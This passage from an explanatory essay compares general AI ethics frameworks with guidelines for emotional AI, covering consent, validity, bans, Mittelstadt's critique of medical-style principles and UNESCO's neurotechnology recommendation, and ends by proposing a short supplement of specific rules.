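Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents and recorded which principles each one mentioned. (Marcello Ienca later helped to develop the concept of mental data.) These were the seven most common:

| Principle | Documents | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
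| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Doing good | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Consent doesn't have its own row because Jobin and colleagues treated it as one of seven terms under freedom and autonomy, which also include choice and empowerment. A document could count towards the 34 for that principle without mentioning consent, though some documents may also discuss consent under privacy.

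The documents agree less than the table suggests. Most call for transparency, which in some means publishing source code, in others explaining how a company uses data, and in a few disclosing investments in AI. Data protection offices and nonprofits mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mainly from companies. On consent, some documents recommend notifying people and asking them, while others say that organisations should not collect data without informed consent. A sign in a shop might satisfy a loose reading of the first rule, but it would not satisfy the second.

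Jobin and colleagues also found principles that conflict in practice. Larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias, but collecting them makes it harder to give people control over their data. This conflict is stronger for emotional AI, because a developer whose software misreads older people's emotions can improve it only by recording more of them, and the people it misreads may be the least willing to help.

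The review also has a geographical gap. The United States and the UK produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country produced one of its own. This matters for emotional AI because people in different cultures may express feelings differently. None of the five sets of emotional AI guidelines that Katirai compared comes from Africa or South America either.

### Why the two counts don't compare

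Comparing these figures with Katirai's doesn't show that emotional AI guidelines neglect transparency. Although 87% of the general documents mention it and only 5 of Katirai's 57 items (9%) concern it, the first percentage is a share of documents and the second is a share of items. If three guideline documents each had ten rules, including one on transparency, 100% of the documents would mention transparency but only 10% of the rules would be about it.

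A fairer comparison counts the sets in which each theme appears. In Katirai's table, transparency appears in two of the five sets, consent in two and privacy in three. But five sets are too few for percentages to mean much. Counting Ong under transparency and consent, which Katirai did not do, would raise each from 40% to 60%.

Both counts also depend on what the reviewers chose to include. Jobin and colleagues counted two editions of *Ethically Aligned Design* as separate documents, and did the same with successive annual reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. An organisation that publishes often therefore affects the totals more.

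### Five points of comparison

Comparing what the texts require is more informative than counting how often they use a word. In the table, "general frameworks" means those of the EU expert group, the OECD and UNESCO (2021), along with the general principles of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The middle column covers the Council of Europe's facial recognition guidelines and UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which deal with data from the face, brain and body.

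| | General frameworks | Texts on faces and neurotechnology | Emotional AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Users, other people affected, and society | People whose faces, brains or bodies provide the data | Mainly users in some sets; everyone analysed in Ong's and the Hume Initiative's |
| Place of consent | One legal basis for using data, or not mentioned | Explicit consent for most private uses of facial recognition; opt-in for neurotechnology at work | A separate duty in most sets since 2019 |
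| What must be disclosed | That people are dealing with AI, and its abilities and limits | Where facial recognition operates, who runs it and why | Also how uncertain the results are, or how the system uses emotional data, in some sets |
| Whether scientific validity is a moral condition | Yes for UNESCO; the IEEE book requires evidence of effectiveness | For neurotechnology on children outside medicine | Yes for Ong and the Hume Initiative |
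| Whether some uses are ruled out | Social scoring and mass surveillance (UNESCO) | Emotion recognition linked to hiring, insurance or education (Council of Europe) | Assessing people (McStay and Pavliscak); a list of unsupported uses (the Hume Initiative) |

The general frameworks protect more people and more interests. They cover jobs, democracy and the environment, which the emotional AI guidelines hardly mention. Katirai points out that the literature on emotion recognition has largely ignored the energy and materials AI uses and the waste it produces. These environmental effects are relevant to whether emotion recognition is worthwhile, because a shop that analyses every face at its door all day uses computing power that a customer survey would not.

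General frameworks are usually weaker at ruling out uses, partly because a text covering all AI would need a very long list of bans. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes one of the few exceptions, the statement that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The EU expert group's text contains no comparable ban. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the text "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject.

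UNESCO's rule on validity comes closest to the concerns about emotional AI. Under it, anyone who chooses an AI method should be able to show that the method rests on rigorous scientific foundations. This is easy for a spam filter, because people agree on what spam is and can check the results. It is harder for a system that infers anger from a voice, and many commercial products would fail under a strict reading of the rule.

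### Testing the call centre against a general checklist

Suppose the phone company in the invented example goes through the EU expert group's seven requirements before it switches on its anger detector:

- Human oversight: a supervisor decides what to do about each flag.
- Robustness: the software sorts 89.5% of calls correctly.
- Privacy: only supervisors can see the scores, and the company deletes the recordings after 45 days.
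- Transparency: a message tells callers that AI analyses their calls and can make mistakes.
- Fairness: the software flags men and women at similar rates.
- Well-being: angry callers reach more patient agents.
- Accountability: the company keeps records for an auditor.

Every answer could be honest even though about seven in ten flags would be wrong, nobody would have asked callers for permission, and the company might never have considered whether listeners' judgements of anger match what callers feel. A careful assessor could raise these problems under robustness or privacy, but the headings don't prompt them to.

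Ong's rules on validity and consent would reveal more of the problem, as would the warning from Hernandez and colleagues against treating a score as the truth. Both sets of guidelines include better questions, but they leave the company to answer them and don't clearly require it to publish the share of flags that are wrong.

### What AI ethics borrowed from medicine

Consent became central to medical ethics only gradually. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes how the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, told doctors to do what they judged best for patients. Patients' choices gained importance later, often after abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 responded partly to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The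 American research rules that Facebook did not have to follow grew out of these reforms.

Medical ethicists now commonly use four principles: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. The EU expert group chose respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand and question what an AI system does. It did not list doing good as a principle. Ong and the Hume Initiative both put doing good at the centre, so in this respect their guidelines are closer to medical ethics than the EU's are. Under both sets, a company would need a reason to think that analysing someone's feelings will help that person, just as a doctor needs a reason to think a treatment will help the patient.

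Mittelstadt doubts that borrowing medicine's principles will produce medicine's results, because AI development lacks four things that make the principles effective.

Doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a professional duty to put it first. Developers in private companies answer mainly to shareholders, and their work has no equivalent of the patient.

Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines, and Mittelstadt finds the codes of their main professional bodies short and theoretical by comparison.

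Hospitals can turn principles into decisions through ethics committees, institutional policies and precedents, but AI companies have no comparably established method. Terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings, so two companies can adopt the same principle and do opposite things.

Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. The IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, can do little more than expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students. A wider analysis of research on codes of conduct found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

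### Does the argument apply to emotional AI?

The problems that general AI ethics frameworks face mostly apply with more force to emotional AI. In a typical commercial use, the customer pays for software that reads someone else's feelings, so their interests can conflict from the start. HireVue's customers were employers, and the applicants had no contract with the company and no say in the design. Distance makes this worse, because professionals behave less ethically when they are far from the people they might harm, as Mittelstadt notes, and a developer will probably never meet an applicant whom the software misread.

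Medicine also has better ways than emotional AI of finding out whether something works. Doctors who disagree about what health is can still agree that a patient's fever has gone, but researchers who disagree about what an emotion is have no equivalent test for whether a system has correctly detected contempt.

Katirai reports that emotional AI was once used mainly for health, and that commercial companies are less constrained in how they handle the data. Stark and Hoey argue that companies should treat emotional data as being as sensitive as health data, which they rarely do. Mittelstadt's objection is weaker when emotional AI stays in a clinic, because a therapist who uses voice analysis still has a therapist's duties to the patient, though the software's developer may not.

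Two other things count in favour of guidelines for emotional AI. The field is narrower than AI as a whole, and Mittelstadt blames the vagueness of AI principles partly on the enormous range of uses they have to cover. Guidelines for one field can be more exact, such as Ong's rule that a buyer should demand proof that the model works on the intended population. The law has also changed since Mittelstadt wrote in 2019. A company in the EU that reads its employees' emotions now risks a large fine, which can stop a banned use but doesn't give the company a duty to act in callers' interests.

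Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI, beginning with areas such as facial recognition for the police. Licensing might work for a firm that specialises in emotion software for hospitals. It would help less with a manager who pastes a recording into a general chatbot and asks whether an employee sounds resentful, because no specialist developer is involved. Mittelstadt's suggestion that AI ethics should judge the business as well as the individual engineer would apply more widely, and the Hume Initiative's principle of emotional primacy already takes this approach.

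### UNESCO's rules on neurotechnology

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system, such as brain implants and headbands that measure brain activity. The recommendation is also important for emotional AI because it covers other data that can reveal mental states. A 2026 guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions lists eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples, and includes emotions among the things they might reveal. The recommendation would therefore cover a watch that estimates its wearer's stress, even though the watch measures nothing in the brain. The guide's examples don't include faces or voices, but the same definition could apply to them.

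According to the guide, governments should:

- require explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects such data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies
- allow neurotechnology at work only after employers have consulted workers and decided jointly with them, and only for individuals who opt in and can opt out at any time
- stop employers from using the data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, or outside working hours
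- keep neurotechnology that only improves performance away from healthy children
- address the ethical problems of "closed-loop environments" and of marketing to people while they sleep

A closed-loop system measures a person, changes what they experience, and measures them again. The chatbot in the virtual reality experiment was a simple closed-loop system. The guide doesn't recommend that governments ban such systems.

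The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work whether or not employees agree, while UNESCO would allow it with both collective and individual consent. UNESCO's approach lets workers keep uses they want, such as a stress monitor they chose together. But in the example of the ten mood scores, each worker who opted in would put more pressure on the rest. UNESCO's text prohibits implicit coercion as well as open threats, so a government could decide that a bonus for sharing scores is coercive, but if it didn't, the scheme might be allowed.

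Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out that the recommendation isn't legally binding. Its influence will depend on which governments write it into law, and it is too early to know which will.

Drafting it also showed how hard it is to define what a separate text should cover. Bulgaria (2024) warned that the definition in a draft could cover almost any technology that can predict neural states, and asked for clearer boundaries. A narrow definition would leave out the watch, but a very broad one might include a chatbot that detects that its user is sad.

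### Does emotional AI need its own guidelines?

People who think general principles are enough can point to two cases. The Hungarian regulator used ordinary data protection law to stop Budapest Bank from analysing its customers' emotions, and EPIC's complaint about HireVue relied on American consumer protection law. In both cases, existing rules already prohibited secrecy or deception. They needed an enforcer, and new voluntary guidelines would not have provided one.

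It is also unclear what is special about emotional AI. After more than three years, members of the IEEE group on emulated empathy were still debating which problems were unique to it. Age estimation, for example, can also be wrong, intrusive and hard to refuse. Grote and Korn, whose paper Katirai reviews, proposed revising the ACM's general code of ethics instead of writing separate guidelines for emotional AI. They suggested using existing law and "middle-range" principles, which are more specific than "respect privacy" but broader than a rule for one product. This would put the guidance in a code that many computer scientists already know, and they wouldn't have to decide whether their chatbot counts as emotional AI.

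Separate guidelines for emotional AI also have drawbacks. A company that makes a stress-monitoring watch could already consult both UNESCO texts, two IEEE standards, the OECD principles, the Hume Initiative's guidelines and several academic checklists. The more documents there are, the easier it is for a company to pick the one that suits it. Separate guidelines may also make emotional AI seem like an accepted product category, which is one of the critics' worries about ethics washing.

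General texts omit the questions that matter most for emotional AI. Data protection law may not fully cover a camera that reports only the mood of a crowd. A developer won't learn from general principles that a frown isn't proof of anger, or what to do when a system built to detect irritation picks up signs of despair. Mittelstadt, who is sceptical of principles, wants more guidelines for particular sectors and cases, because people discover what a principle requires only when they apply it.

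The facial recognition guidelines support the case for technology-specific rules. Because they cover one technology, they could list specific uses to prohibit, including emotion recognition in hiring. The EU adopted its own ban on that use three years later. The IEEE group separately reached a similar conclusion. Its members couldn't agree on what was unique to empathic AI, but they broadly agreed that it could cause harm at a new level of intimacy and deserved its own rules.

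A related disagreement is whether existing rights protect feelings well enough. The IEEE group left this open, but one of its members, Angelo Ferraro, argues that people already have "affective rights" under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If he is right, no new right is necessary, but someone still has to work out how existing rights apply to, for example, a microphone in a call centre.

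Both sides could accept a short supplement to the general frameworks, in place of a complete parallel set. It would not need to repeat that AI should be fair and secure. It could apply to any system that someone uses to infer or influence feelings, whatever its maker calls it, and ask for:

- evidence that the system detects what people feel, or a plain statement that it only detects what observers perceive
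- the share of its flags that are wrong where it will be used
- consent from the people it analyses, and not just from the customer
- a list of settings, such as hiring, where consent doesn't make it acceptable
- a plan for signs of serious distress

A supplement like this would solve the definition problem for chatbots, since it would depend on what a company does with users' feelings and not on how it markets the product. Enforcement would still require a regulator, a large buyer or a professional body to make compliance a condition of something the company wants, such as a contract or a licence.
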